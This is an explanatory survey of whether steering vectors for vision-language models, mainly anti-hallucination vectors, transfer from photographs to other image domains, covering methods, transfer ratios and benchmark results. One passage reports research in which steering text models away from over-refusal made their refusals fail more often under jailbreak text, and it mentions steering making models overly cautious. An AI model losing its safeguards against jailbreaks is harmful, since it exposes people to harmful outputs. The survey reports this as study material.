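# Whether vision-language steering vectors generalise across image domains and distribution shift

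## What is a steering vector in a vision-language model, and what does it mean for one to generalise?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text in reply. Such models caption photographs, answer questions about them and transcribe documents. They also hallucinate, meaning they state something the image does not show, such as a dog in a picture of an empty garden. Retraining can reduce the problem but takes a lot of data and computing. A steering vector is a remedy that needs less of both. It is a fixed list of numbers that an engineer adds to the model's internal activations while the model runs, to push the output towards or away from some behaviour. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

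Steering vectors are often used to reduce hallucination, but some researchers steer for better counting, and *Dr. No* (2026) describes steering a model to decline questions that its input does not support. In most of this work the vector comes from everyday photographs, simple rendered scenes or plain text. A hospital that wants fewer invented findings in its X-ray reports has quite different images, and it needs to know whether the vector will still work on them. Generalising to new images can mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of where in the model the vector is added.

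### From image to answer

Most current vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, set out the path from image to answer in a notation that this account follows loosely. Suppose the input is a photograph of a street and the question "Is there a bus?". The encoder divides the photograph into small square patches and turns them into a sequence of feature vectors z₁, …, zₘ. The projector, often a network of only two or three layers, maps each feature vector to the width that the language model works with:

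pᵢ = proj(zᵢ)

These pᵢ are the image tokens. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), each image of 448 by 448 pixels became 256 image tokens in all three models studied. A lookup table converts the words of the question into text tokens e₁, …, eₙ, and the model joins the image and text tokens into one sequence, [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ].

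The language model then processes image tokens and text tokens in the same way. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's current activation. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, lets the text tokens draw on the image tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the activation at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. Steering changes the activation of token i at layer ℓ, written h(i, ℓ), which is a list of a few thousand numbers (3,584 in the Qwen2.5-VL model that Savietto and colleagues used).

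Real models are more complicated than this outline. In Qwen3-VL, a projector compresses each 2×2 block of features into one image token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The model also uses a scheme called DeepStack, which takes features from three further levels of the encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model, so the image enters four times. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested which entry the answers depend on by recolouring one object in a photograph at some entries and not at others. Qwen3-VL's answers depended on the entry at the input. The original DeepStack model's answers depended on the later entries, where recolouring the object changed 63% of the answers about it, compared with 5% for recolouring at the input. The best place to intervene on image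 tokens may therefore differ even between models that share a design.

Image tokens and text tokens also differ greatly in length (L2 norm). *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports their average lengths at the input to the language model. In Qwen-2.5-VL, image tokens averaged 56.88 and text tokens 0.86; in GLM-4.1V, the averages were 4.58 and 0.80. A steering vector of length 1 added at that point would be longer than a typical Qwen text token but less than 2% of the length of a typical Qwen image token. Activations tend to grow with depth, so the ratios will be different at a middle layer, but the same steering strength need not change every token by the same proportion.

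### The steering rule, and how to find a vector

The rule itself is short:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v the steering vector, α the steering strength and h′ the activation the model carries forward. For example, in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave the model PaliGemma 2 a plain yellow-orange image and added a vector for "red" to its image tokens at layer 20. As α rose, the model's preferred colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange, which peaked at α = 50, and then to red above α = 75. They derived the vector without images, from the text-only language model that PaliGemma 2 is built on.

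There are three common ways to obtain v. The simplest is the difference of means, which some papers call mean shift. A researcher collects activations from cases that show the behaviour (a set P) and from cases that do not (a set N), averages each set and subtracts:

v = (1/|P|) Σ h over P − (1/|N|) Σ h over N

The vector then depends on the choice of P and N. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) contrasts altered images, such as a blue banana, with the originals, and averages over all token positions. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the image the same and changes which object the prompt refers to. Gan and colleagues used only sentences, with the words that carry a concept such as counting in P and other words from the same sentences in N. Savietto and colleagues used a closely related formula, subtracting the average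 over all activations from the average for one concept.

A probe direction comes from a classifier instead. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict from an activation whether the behaviour is present,

ŷ = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squashes the result to a probability between 0 and 1, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The steering vector is the weight vector scaled to length 1, v = w/‖w‖. Since an activation usually has more dimensions than the researcher has examples, Gan and colleagues first compressed the activations to half as many dimensions as they had sentences, and mapped the result back afterwards. The weakness of the method is that a classifier needs only some direction that separates its training examples. Savietto and colleagues suspect that their plain probes found shortcuts of this kind, because those vectors mostly steered worse than class averages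 did.

The remaining method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that someone trains to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features out of a very large stock. Feature k has a direction dₖ of length 1 and an amount aₖ, which is zero for most features on any given input:

aₖ = σ(uₖ·h + cₖ) and ĥ = b + Σ aₖdₖ

Here σ sets negative values to zero, and uₖ, cₖ and b are learned. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty, λ Σ aₖ, that keeps the number of active features small. To steer, one finds the features that match the concept and uses their directions as v. Gan and colleagues found fewer than ten such features per concept among the 16,000 or more, and averaged them.

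A variant in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets one feature's activation to a chosen value α and decodes the result. This shifts the reconstruction by (α − aₖ)dₖ. The direction dₖ is fixed, but the size of the shift depends on aₖ, the feature's original activation for that input. With this method, the autoencoder's features must generalise as well as the steering direction. The autoencoder learned them from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs, and they may not describe an ultrasound scan well.

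There are other ways to compute a steering vector. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, compute many individual differences and keep their main common direction. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, find v by gradient descent on a single training example. Both methods produce fixed vectors and apply them by the rule above.

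### Where the vector goes

One can add v in the encoder, before the language model receives any input. Liu and colleagues do this at every layer and position of the encoder, and add a separate vector with its own strength in the language model. The sparse autoencoder variant also acts on encoder features, and it changes LLaVA's text output without altering its language model.

Inside the language model, there are more options for which tokens to steer. Shi and colleagues added one vector to all the image tokens. Gan and colleagues compared steering image tokens, text tokens and both. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues steered text-only models at just the last token, from which the model produces its answer. Steering each new token as the model generates it is also common.

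The choice of which tokens to steer depends on the layer. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) replaced activations in one run of a model with activations from another, the donor run, and measured how much a matching donor helped. For image tokens, the benefit was 0.960 at the first layer and 0.374 at layer 24. For text tokens, there was no benefit in the earliest layers and a benefit of 0.364 at layer 24, plausibly because attention had by then copied image information into the text positions. A steering vector that works on image tokens in an early layer may therefore have little effect on the same tokens in a later one.

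### What has to carry over besides the direction

Anyone who takes a vector to a new kind of image takes a whole recipe along with it. Written out in full, the rule is

h′(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ) + α·g(i)·v for every token i in a chosen set,

where g(i) is a rule for when to steer, equal to 1 throughout in the simplest case. The layer ℓ, the strength α, the set of tokens and the rule g all came from somewhere, generally from trial and error on source-domain data. For the small PaliGemma 2 model Gan and colleagues searched 16 layers and six strengths on CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual questions. They then froze the best layer and strength for five other datasets. They did, however, use 25 or 50 examples from each new dataset to decide between image tokens, text tokens and both. The vector in that experiment is a transferred vector in the strict sense, since the target supplied none of the data behind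 it, but the recipe as a whole had a little help.

Strength is probably the most sensitive setting. Gan and colleagues tried values from 10 to 60 for unit-length vectors in PaliGemma 2, but only 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, whose activations are much smaller. The right strength also depends on which tokens are steered. In text-only experiments on a Gemma model, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths of up to 5 when steering every prompt token and up to 50 when steering only the last one. If images from a new domain produce larger or smaller activations, or more image tokens, a strength that suited photographs may be too weak or strong enough to ruin the output.

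*Steer Where It Matters* (2026) argues that steering every generated word equally disturbs many that needed no correction, and that steering should concentrate on words that depend on the image. *SteerVLM* (Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small trained network to set the amount of steering for each token and each dimension. Savietto and colleagues use no global α. They measure how strongly an activation points along the old concept, remove that much of it, and add the same amount along the new one. These methods might adapt better to unfamiliar images, but a network trained on photographs to set the steering strength can itself fail on scans.

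### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs on which a researcher built a method and the inputs it meets in use. Papers apply the phrase "out of distribution" to very different things:

- Another benchmark of similar images. Liu and colleagues test on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects, and on CHAIR, which scores captions. Both use photographs from the same collection, MSCOCO, so the task changes and the images hardly do.
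- Synthetic to real. Savietto and colleagues built colour vectors from drawings of plain shapes, with one exact shade per colour, and applied them to photographs. The shift can also run the other way.
- Another camera or hospital. These are still chest X-rays, or still road scenes, but the device, the settings and the mix of patients or places are new.
- Another image domain, as when a vector from holiday snaps meets a satellite image. This is the shift that most of the high-stakes uses involve.
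- Degraded images: blur, noise, fog, poor contrast, heavy compression. The content is the same but less of it gets through, and the model may process it differently. When Du and colleagues mildly blurred the image at the input of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, conflicting features at the later entries changed 81% of answers about stripes, up from 20% with a clean input.
- Images that an adversary has altered. Here somebody picks the change because it makes the model fail, and it may be too small for a person to notice. Good results under random noise are weak evidence about this case.

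In practice, several shifts often occur together. Radiology differs from everyday photography in its images, in the questions people ask about them, and in the vocabulary of a correct answer. Tan and colleagues found, in experiments that used no images, that changing the prompt was enough to make a vector fail for some behaviours. If a vector fails when an experiment swaps photographs for X-rays and everyday questions for clinical ones, that experiment alone cannot show which change caused the failure.

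It also matters where the vector came from. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, improved the accuracy of the image encoder CLIP on nine datasets, but they trained their sparse autoencoders on unlabelled images from the target domain. Their result is useful evidence about in-domain vectors, but it does not show whether a vector works in other domains. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, make the same distinction for text models, between steering that works in a given setting and a vector that is useful outside the setting that produced it. One of their models barely responded to steering on two of three question sets, yet vectors from those two sets worked on the third.

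A claim that steering generalises can mean that steering works within a new domain, that a vector carries over between similar datasets, or that a vector from photographs works on a different kind of image. Evidence for either of the first two is not evidence for the third.

### The transfer ratio

A single number helps to compare experiments. The transfer ratio divides the improvement from the transferred vector by the improvement from an in-domain vector, with both measured on the same target-domain test set:

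transfer ratio = (E₀ − Eₜ) / (E₀ − Eᵢ)

E₀ is the error rate without steering, Eₜ the rate with the transferred vector and Eᵢ the rate with the in-domain vector. In an invented example, a model makes errors on 30% of questions about a set of scans. A vector built from other scans of the same kind lowers this to 20%, and a vector built from photographs lowers it to 26%. The ratio is (30 − 26)/(30 − 20) = 0.4, so the photograph vector achieves two-fifths of the in-domain vector's improvement.

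A ratio of 1 means that the transferred vector works as well as the in-domain one. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance when there is too little target-domain data to build a good in-domain vector. A negative ratio means that the transferred vector made performance worse. If the photograph vector had raised the error to 33%, the ratio would be −0.3.

The ratio is meaningless when the in-domain vector has no effect, because the denominator is zero or close to it. Nguyen and colleagues note this about their smallest model, where a near-zero effect shows that there was little to transfer rather than that transfer failed. A small in-domain gain also makes the ratio unreliable. On 500 test questions, an error rate of 30% has a standard error of about two points, so a gain of one point can produce almost any ratio by chance. If both vectors increase errors, the ratio is positive and can look like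 successful transfer. The ratio should therefore always be reported with the three error rates used to calculate it.

Tan and colleagues published a similar measure earlier, "relative steerability", which divides the effect of a vector from one setting by the effect of the target setting's own vector. To measure each effect, they steer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, record how strongly the model prefers the intended answer at each, and take the slope of a line fitted to the results. Using several strengths is an advantage over the error-rate version.

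*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows why. The paper uses a slightly different ratio, a vector's effect when a text model acts as a tool-using agent divided by its effect in ordinary chat, but the difficulty is general. In all five cases that allowed the comparison, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others; in one it ran from 3.877 to 0.590. Often the vector still worked in the new setting but needed a different strength. In the invented example, suppose a new α brings the photograph vector's error down from 26% to 22%. The ratio is then 0.8, which means most of the apparent failure came from the strength rather than the direction. Finding the new α takes labelled target-domain data, though, so a hospital without any would be left with the ratio of 0.4.

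Error rates can also make a vector look better than it is. Shi and colleagues warn that steering against hallucinated objects may make a model overly cautious, and a model that mentions fewer objects will invent fewer. It is therefore worth also computing a ratio for the objects the model correctly reports. An average improvement can include inputs that steering made worse. Tan and colleagues found behaviours for which steering pushed almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction, even in the setting the vector came from. A ratio of 0.4 could come from a vector that helps a little on every scan, or from one that helps a great deal on some scans and does damage on others.

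## Why might a direction found on photographs fail on other images?

A steering vector found on photographs can fail on other images, such as chest X-rays, if the behaviour changes activations differently in each domain, or if the rest of the model responds differently to the same vector. A difference in appearance alone need not cause failure. Taking a difference of means cancels whatever stays constant within one kind of image, so photographs and X-rays can lie far apart in activation space and still yield the same vector.

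### What the subtraction removes

Take one layer and one token position, and suppose a researcher records activations there for photographs and for scans, some with a hallucination and some without. Each activation is a sum of five parts:

h = μ + δ(d) + β(y) + γ(d, y) + ε

Here d is the image domain, and y is 1 if the model hallucinates and 0 if it does not. The overall mean activation is μ, and the domain offset δ(d) is the average activation in domain d minus μ. The behaviour effect β(y) is the change that accompanies hallucination in every domain, and the interaction γ(d, y) is any further change that is specific to some domains. The noise ε varies between inputs and averages to zero. Statisticians split single numbers the same way in a two-way analysis of variance. The split assumes nothing about the model, because the interaction includes whatever the other terms miss.

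The difference of means on photographs is then

v(photo) = [β(1) − β(0)] + [γ(photo, 1) − γ(photo, 0)] + sampling noise

Both averages contain μ and δ(photo), so these cancel, however large the offset is. The same happens for scans, and the two vectors differ by

v(photo) − v(scan) = [γ(photo, 1) − γ(photo, 0)] − [γ(scan, 1) − γ(scan, 0)] + sampling noise

If hallucination shifts the activations in the same way whatever the image, the interaction between hallucination and domain is zero, and the vectors from the two domains match. The domain offsets cancel only if the hallucinating and non-hallucinating examples contain the same mix of domains. If scans make up 70% of the hallucinating examples and 30% of the others, the vector still contains 0.4 times the gap between the domain offsets, which may be larger than the shift caused by hallucination.

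Only measurement can show how large the interaction is. The closest measurements are of CLIP's image and text encoders. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) found that CLIP's embedding of a phrase with an attribute and an object is roughly the sum of a part for the attribute and a part for the object. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) gives the general theory, with a separate term for each pair of factors, and includes examples where training creates additive structure and one where training destroys it. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) approximated CLIP embeddings of whole scenes by sums of object parts. The sums accounted for 90% and 92% of the variance for text but only 75% and 84% for images. Replacing one object in a scene is a much smaller change than replacing a photograph with an X-ray, so the interaction between hallucination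 and image domain could well be larger than the unexplained variance in these results suggests.

### What the cosine between two vectors shows

The cosine of the angle between the photograph vector and the scan vector measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Nguyen and colleagues put the standard deviation of a chance cosine at 0.016 to 0.020 for the models in their study. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far larger than chance would produce, and suggests that the two domains share a good part of the behaviour effect.

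A low cosine is harder to interpret, since it can come from a real interaction or from too few examples. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio that helps here:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance within P + total variance within N)

With n independent examples in each set, the squared length of the sampling error is about ‖v‖²/(n × SNR), so two vectors from separate samples of the same domain should have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 1/(n × SNR)). If the SNR is 0.02, 50 examples per set give a cosine of only 0.5, even with no interaction, and 1,000 examples give 0.95. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) observed this effect of sample size in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely between samples, while vectors from 200 to 500 examples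 had cosines above 0.99 with each other. A low cosine between photographs and scans is therefore hard to interpret without first splitting the scans in half and checking how well the vectors from the two halves agree.

Even a precise cosine similarity describes only geometry. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) distinguishes between predicting a label and intervening. A direction that predicts a label shows what can be read from the activations. Claiming that an intervention works is a stronger claim, because it concerns what happens when the activations change.

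### The same push can get a different response

Let f be an output of interest, such as the model's preference for "yes" over "no" when asked whether a scan shows a fracture. Let g(x) be the gradient of f with respect to the activation on input x, that is, a list of how fast f changes as each entry of the activation changes. For a small push, the effect of steering is

Δf ≈ α g(x)·v

The vector v is fixed, but g(x) depends on the image. In an invented example with two dimensions, suppose v = (2, 1), with g = (1, 0.2) on photographs and g = (0.5, −0.8) on scans. The effect per unit of α is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2 on photographs. On scans it is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, so more than 90% of the effect has gone although the vector has not changed. Two other vectors of similar length show how little the cosine reveals about this:

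| Vector | Cosine with v | Effect on photographs | Effect on scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.95 | 1.8 | −0.45 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The second vector is close to v and pushes scans the wrong way. The third is perpendicular to v and works best on scans.

Real models show the same mismatch. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out that adding a vector perpendicular to the gradients of all the outputs to a steering vector leaves the outputs unchanged, to first order. Many different vectors can therefore have the same effect. For five traits in two text models, they compared the difference of means with the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores of the steered outputs differed by at most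 about a quarter of a standard deviation. This result is weaker than it looks, because the comparison doesn't include an unsteered model, and two vectors that both had very little effect would also produce similar scores.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring the change from the unsteered model. They steered text models to acknowledge a hint in the prompt. In their largest model, vectors found by optimisation were almost perpendicular to the difference of means (cosines within 0.04 of zero) but worked about as well. Another model barely responded to steering on two of the three question sets, even though its vectors from different sets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other.

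They also found that a transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with how well the target setting responded to its own vector (0.87 across types of hint and 0.97 across question sets), and hardly at all with how well the transferred vector had worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Part of the strong correlation comes from using the same test questions for both measurements. When each measurement used a separate half of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75, partly because the samples were smaller. The pattern fits the formula, in which g(x) belongs to the target, and it means that a strong result on photographs is poor evidence that a vector will work on scans.

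In the invented example, restoring an effect of 2.2 on scans would take an α eleven times as large, but the formula is reliable only for small pushes. Its error grows roughly with α², at a rate set by the second derivatives, as the bound in *First-Order Steering* (2026) shows. The exact first-order correction also depends on the input, so that paper's method replaces it with its average over a dataset, which is the constant that minimises the average squared error. This works well for inputs that respond like the average, but a new domain may have few of them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) likewise links the stability of steering to whether a direction changes the outputs consistently across contexts.

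More generally, Tan and colleagues argue that success on familiar inputs shows that the model is roughly linear near those inputs, which is true of any smooth function over a small enough region. To transfer to distant inputs, the same direction must work across a much larger region.

### The size of the activations

Even if the direction is right, the same vector has a smaller effect where activations are larger, whether the difference is between domains or between image and text tokens. Most language models normalise an activation before the next layer processes it, so larger activations correspond to a smaller g(x) in the formula. An engineer can compensate for this, though not for a wrong direction, by scaling α to the average length of the activations in the new domain, which requires scans but no labels.

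*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that steering two text models towards a task had almost no effect when the vector was the same size as the change that the task itself produces at that layer. The conventional vector, which is much larger, did change the answers. Steering at the conventional scale may therefore be well outside the range where the first-order formula is accurate.

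### What else the contrast picks up

In real data, the two sets of examples differ in ways other than hallucination, which the decomposition ignored, and the difference of means includes them all. Photographs that provoke hallucinations may be more cluttered than the rest, or lead to longer captions. If 70% of the hallucinating examples are cluttered scenes and 40% of the others are, the vector contains 0.3 times the model's direction for clutter. This component might even help on new photographs, where clutter and hallucination still go together, but on X-rays it is at best useless and may steer the model towards something unrelated.

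Bhattarai and Alhanai used artificial activations with a known true direction to test how such contamination affects the result. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), and only weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33). A low ratio is therefore a useful warning, but a high ratio is less reassuring because a confound that cleanly separates the two sets also raises it.

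In vision-language models, the wording of the question is a common confound. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) searched for sparse autoencoder features that are more active on spatial questions, such as whether one object is left of another. They then replaced the questions with neutral ones, such as a request to describe how the items are arranged. About 60% of the candidate features stayed active. The rest had apparently responded to words like "left" and "above" rather than to the image. Without this filter, a steering vector built from the same contrast would mix responses to the wording with responses to the image. Huang recommends similar checks for text models, including paraphrases and matched statements with the labels reversed, and probe directions need the same checks.

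### Might vectors about wording travel better?

A steering vector can act mainly on how the model words its answer, for instance by making "no" more likely, or mainly on what the model identifies in the image. The first kind may generalise better because the last layer uses a single fixed matrix to convert an activation into a score for every word. Apart from the effect of normalisation, a word's score therefore responds to changes in that activation in the same way for a photograph and a scan, so g(x) barely changes direction there. In earlier layers, g(x) depends on what the encoder produced and what later layers do with it, especially for visual content.

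Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, steered the model LLaVA at its last layer, using everyday photographs. A vector meant to change "yes" to "no" switched 828 answers, and accuracy on questions about numbers fell by less than two points. But accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 90.82% to 69.03%, because the vector pushes the model towards "no" whether or not that is correct. Even if a vector like this had exactly the same effect on X-rays, it could be useless for answering questions about them correctly.

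*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that when steering vectors were moved between text tasks, their success depended on how natural the trait was in the new task. Radiologists have their own conventions for expressing doubt, so a vector for cautious everyday prose may not suit their reports. Wording and visual findings are also hard to separate in those reports.

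The hypothesis that visual vectors transfer less well than wording vectors is easy enough to test. A researcher would build a wording vector from photographs by keeping the images fixed and changing only the wording of the answers, and a visual vector by keeping the wording fixed and changing the images. The researcher would add both at the same layer, since otherwise depth alone could explain the result, then build the same two vectors from scans and compare the transfer ratios. If the visual vector's ratio is as high as the wording vector's, the hypothesis is wrong.

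### What happened in text models

The reliability of steering vectors has been tested for longer in text models than in vision-language models. Tan and colleagues ran the main early test in 2024, using 40 multiple-choice datasets on traits such as sycophancy and two models, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. They found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. They also randomised whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, so that the vector could not simply encode a letter. Steering still worked better when the intended answer had one of the two labels, and which label that was varied between datasets. The same happened with "yes" and "no". In some datasets, these label biases explained much of the variation in steering's effect between inputs.

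They then added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked well before the change tended to work well after it, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But the vectors worked less well on average, and were brittle for several behaviours, even though the added instructions were only a sentence or two long and the questions stayed the same. Transfer was somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, though the relationship was weak (−0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability). This is inconvenient because people mostly want a vector for situations where the model behaves badly in a way it did not before.

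Later studies mostly confirm this picture and partly explain it. Braun and colleagues, also using Llama 2, found that steering lowered the preference for the intended answer on about a third of inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across 36 datasets. Vectors from seven ways of writing the training prompts performed similarly, although their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Steering worked best where the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the same relationship with 250 training pairs and 500 separate test prompts. Across six newer models and 38 datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of 0.76 between the signal-to-noise ratio and the effect of steering. Both the agreement between differences and the signal-to-noise ratio were calculated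 from the dataset that supplied the vector, and the tests used held-out questions from the same dataset. These measures therefore help predict whether a vector found on photographs will work on other photographs, but predicting whether it will work on scans would require calculating them on labelled scans.

The effect of steering also depends on the model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, whereas the original papers had used only a few models. Many models did not improve and some got worse. The study is only partly about steering vectors, because one of the methods, DoLa, compares the predictions of different layers and adds no vector.

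The most worrying result for safety is that steering can weaken refusals that nobody meant to change. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four text models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They compared five methods, and trained each on examples meant to preserve refusal of harmful requests. With a difference of means, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered more of the harmless requests, both on the benchmark used to build the vector (from 84% to 92%) and on a different one (from 43% to 58%). Its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. By the usual standards, this vector works, transfers and does little harm. But when they put jailbreak text (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) in front of the harmful requests, steering lowered the safety score from 0.55 to 0.27. The score on jailbreaks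 fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 0.05 and 0.30.

Their explanation is that jailbreak text moves the activations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones, so steering towards compliance affects both. Steering the models to rely more on a supplied passage had a similar side effect, making them easier to mislead with irrelevant text. The vision-language equivalent would be a vector that reduces only invented objects in photographs but reduces both invented and real findings on scans.

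### When the model changes too

Specialist systems often use a model fine-tuned for the job, so the model changes along with the images. Khayatan and colleagues studied the effect of fine-tuning alone by training LLaVA further on photographs chosen for places, colours or sentiments. For words such as "bus" and "dog", they grouped the activations into 20 clusters before and after training, treated the centre of each cluster as a concept, and looked up which words the model associated most strongly with it. Some concepts stayed recognisable but gained associations with the new topic. Others changed completely, and more training moved them further from the originals.

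The changes were partly predictable. For each concept, the researchers averaged the shift in activation over its images and added it to the original centre. The result usually shared more words with the fine-tuned concept than the original had, but recovery was incomplete. Recovery was better when the shifts of individual images agreed in direction, and the correlation between the two was 0.65 in the model trained on colours.

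What this does to a steering vector follows from another subtraction. A vector that steers from concept i to concept j is the difference between their centres, uⱼ − uᵢ. If fine-tuning moves the centres by Δᵢ and Δⱼ, the vector should become

(uⱼ − uᵢ) + (Δⱼ − Δᵢ)

A shift common to both concepts cancels, just as the domain offset did. Khayatan and colleagues found that some concepts changed much more than others, so part of the shift will usually remain. Engineers who have both models could estimate it by running the same images through each.

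Fine-tuning doesn't always ruin a vector, though. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between base, instruction-tuned and maths-tuned versions of the same text models. Most of the swapped vectors gave the receiving model a worthwhile share of the gain it got from its own. This is an easier test than turning a general model into a radiology system, because all the versions did the same kind of task on the same kind of input.

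If a vector found on photographs fails in a specialist system, testing it in that system on ordinary photographs can help identify the cause. Failure on those photographs too points to the fine-tuning. If the vector works on photographs and fails only on scans, the cause is the images or the questions that come with them.

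## How well do vectors transfer between benchmarks, and between synthetic images and photographs?

Steering vectors often work on benchmarks that weren't used to build them, and vectors made from drawings or plain text can work on photographs. But these shifts are smaller than the shift from photographs to X-rays. Most of the test images show everyday objects, faces or simple rendered scenes, and some experiments adjust part of the method for the new data.

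### VTI and its fifty examples

Visual and textual intervention (VTI) is a standard steering method for reducing hallucinations, and later papers use it as a baseline. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and Zou, 2025), first released in 2024 and published at a conference the next year, introduced the method. VTI needs only 50 example images, each with an accurate caption and a copy of that caption to which a GPT model has added hallucinations.

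The textual vector comes from the captions. For each example i, the researchers run the model on the image with either caption and subtract the activations at the last token:

Δᵢ = h(image i, accurate caption i) − h(image i, hallucinated caption i)

Principal component analysis then reduces the 50 differences to one direction per layer, which removes much of what is specific to a single image or caption.

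When Liu and colleagues added noise to images, about 15% of the image encoder's features varied a great deal, although the content of the images had not changed. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucination, while noise without averaging tended to increase it. Averaging for every new image would be slow and lose detail, so VTI estimates the effect of averaging in advance, as a visual vector. It masks each example image in 50 random ways, averages the encoder's activations over the masked copies and subtracts the activations for the intact image. Principal component analysis again reduces the results to one direction, here for each layer and position.

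The 50 examples all come from one dataset, which Liu and colleagues do not name when describing their method. Two of their three tests, POPE (27,000 questions) and CHAIR (500 images to caption), use MSCOCO photographs. The third, MMHAL-Bench, has eight types of question, including counting and spatial relations, so it adds more variety in questions than in images.

VTI improved results on all three benchmarks. On POPE, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% for InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% for Qwen-VL. On CHAIR, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with at least one invented object fell from 51.0% to 35.8%. The visual vector alone lowered it to 43.2%, and the textual vector alone to 41.0%. On MMHAL-Bench, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate fell from 0.62 to 0.51.

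Liu and colleagues describe the vectors as independent of task and dataset because the same ones served in every test. This independence doesn't extend to the strengths, which came from a grid search over ten values for each vector. None of the tests used images very different from everyday photographs, so the results show at most transfer between tasks and similar datasets. In another experiment, the visual vector, which Liu and colleagues built with random masks, also made the encoder's features more stable when images were altered by blur, noise, brightness changes and elastic distortion. This experiment measured the stability of the features, and stable features can still lead to wrong answers.

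Later papers found side effects of VTI that the original tests could easily miss. *Revis* (2026) reports that VTI reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 14% to 9%, but also lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual reasoning, from 70.18 to 56.38. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) examines how VTI's strength relates to output length, and finds that VTI changes how the token that ends the text competes with other tokens. Shorter captions have fewer chances to include an invented object, but this probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. In Liu and colleagues' own test, LLaVA's captions became only 8% shorter while the share with an invented object fell by 30%, and the captions mentioned slightly more of the objects actually present.

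### Vectors from text, tested on five benchmarks

Gan and colleagues tested transfer between benchmarks more directly. They took their vectors from text-only models, so the vectors have no source image domain. Images affected only the choice of layer and strength, which they made on CV-Bench. They steered PaliGemma 2 (3 and 10 billion parameters) and Idefics3 (8 billion).

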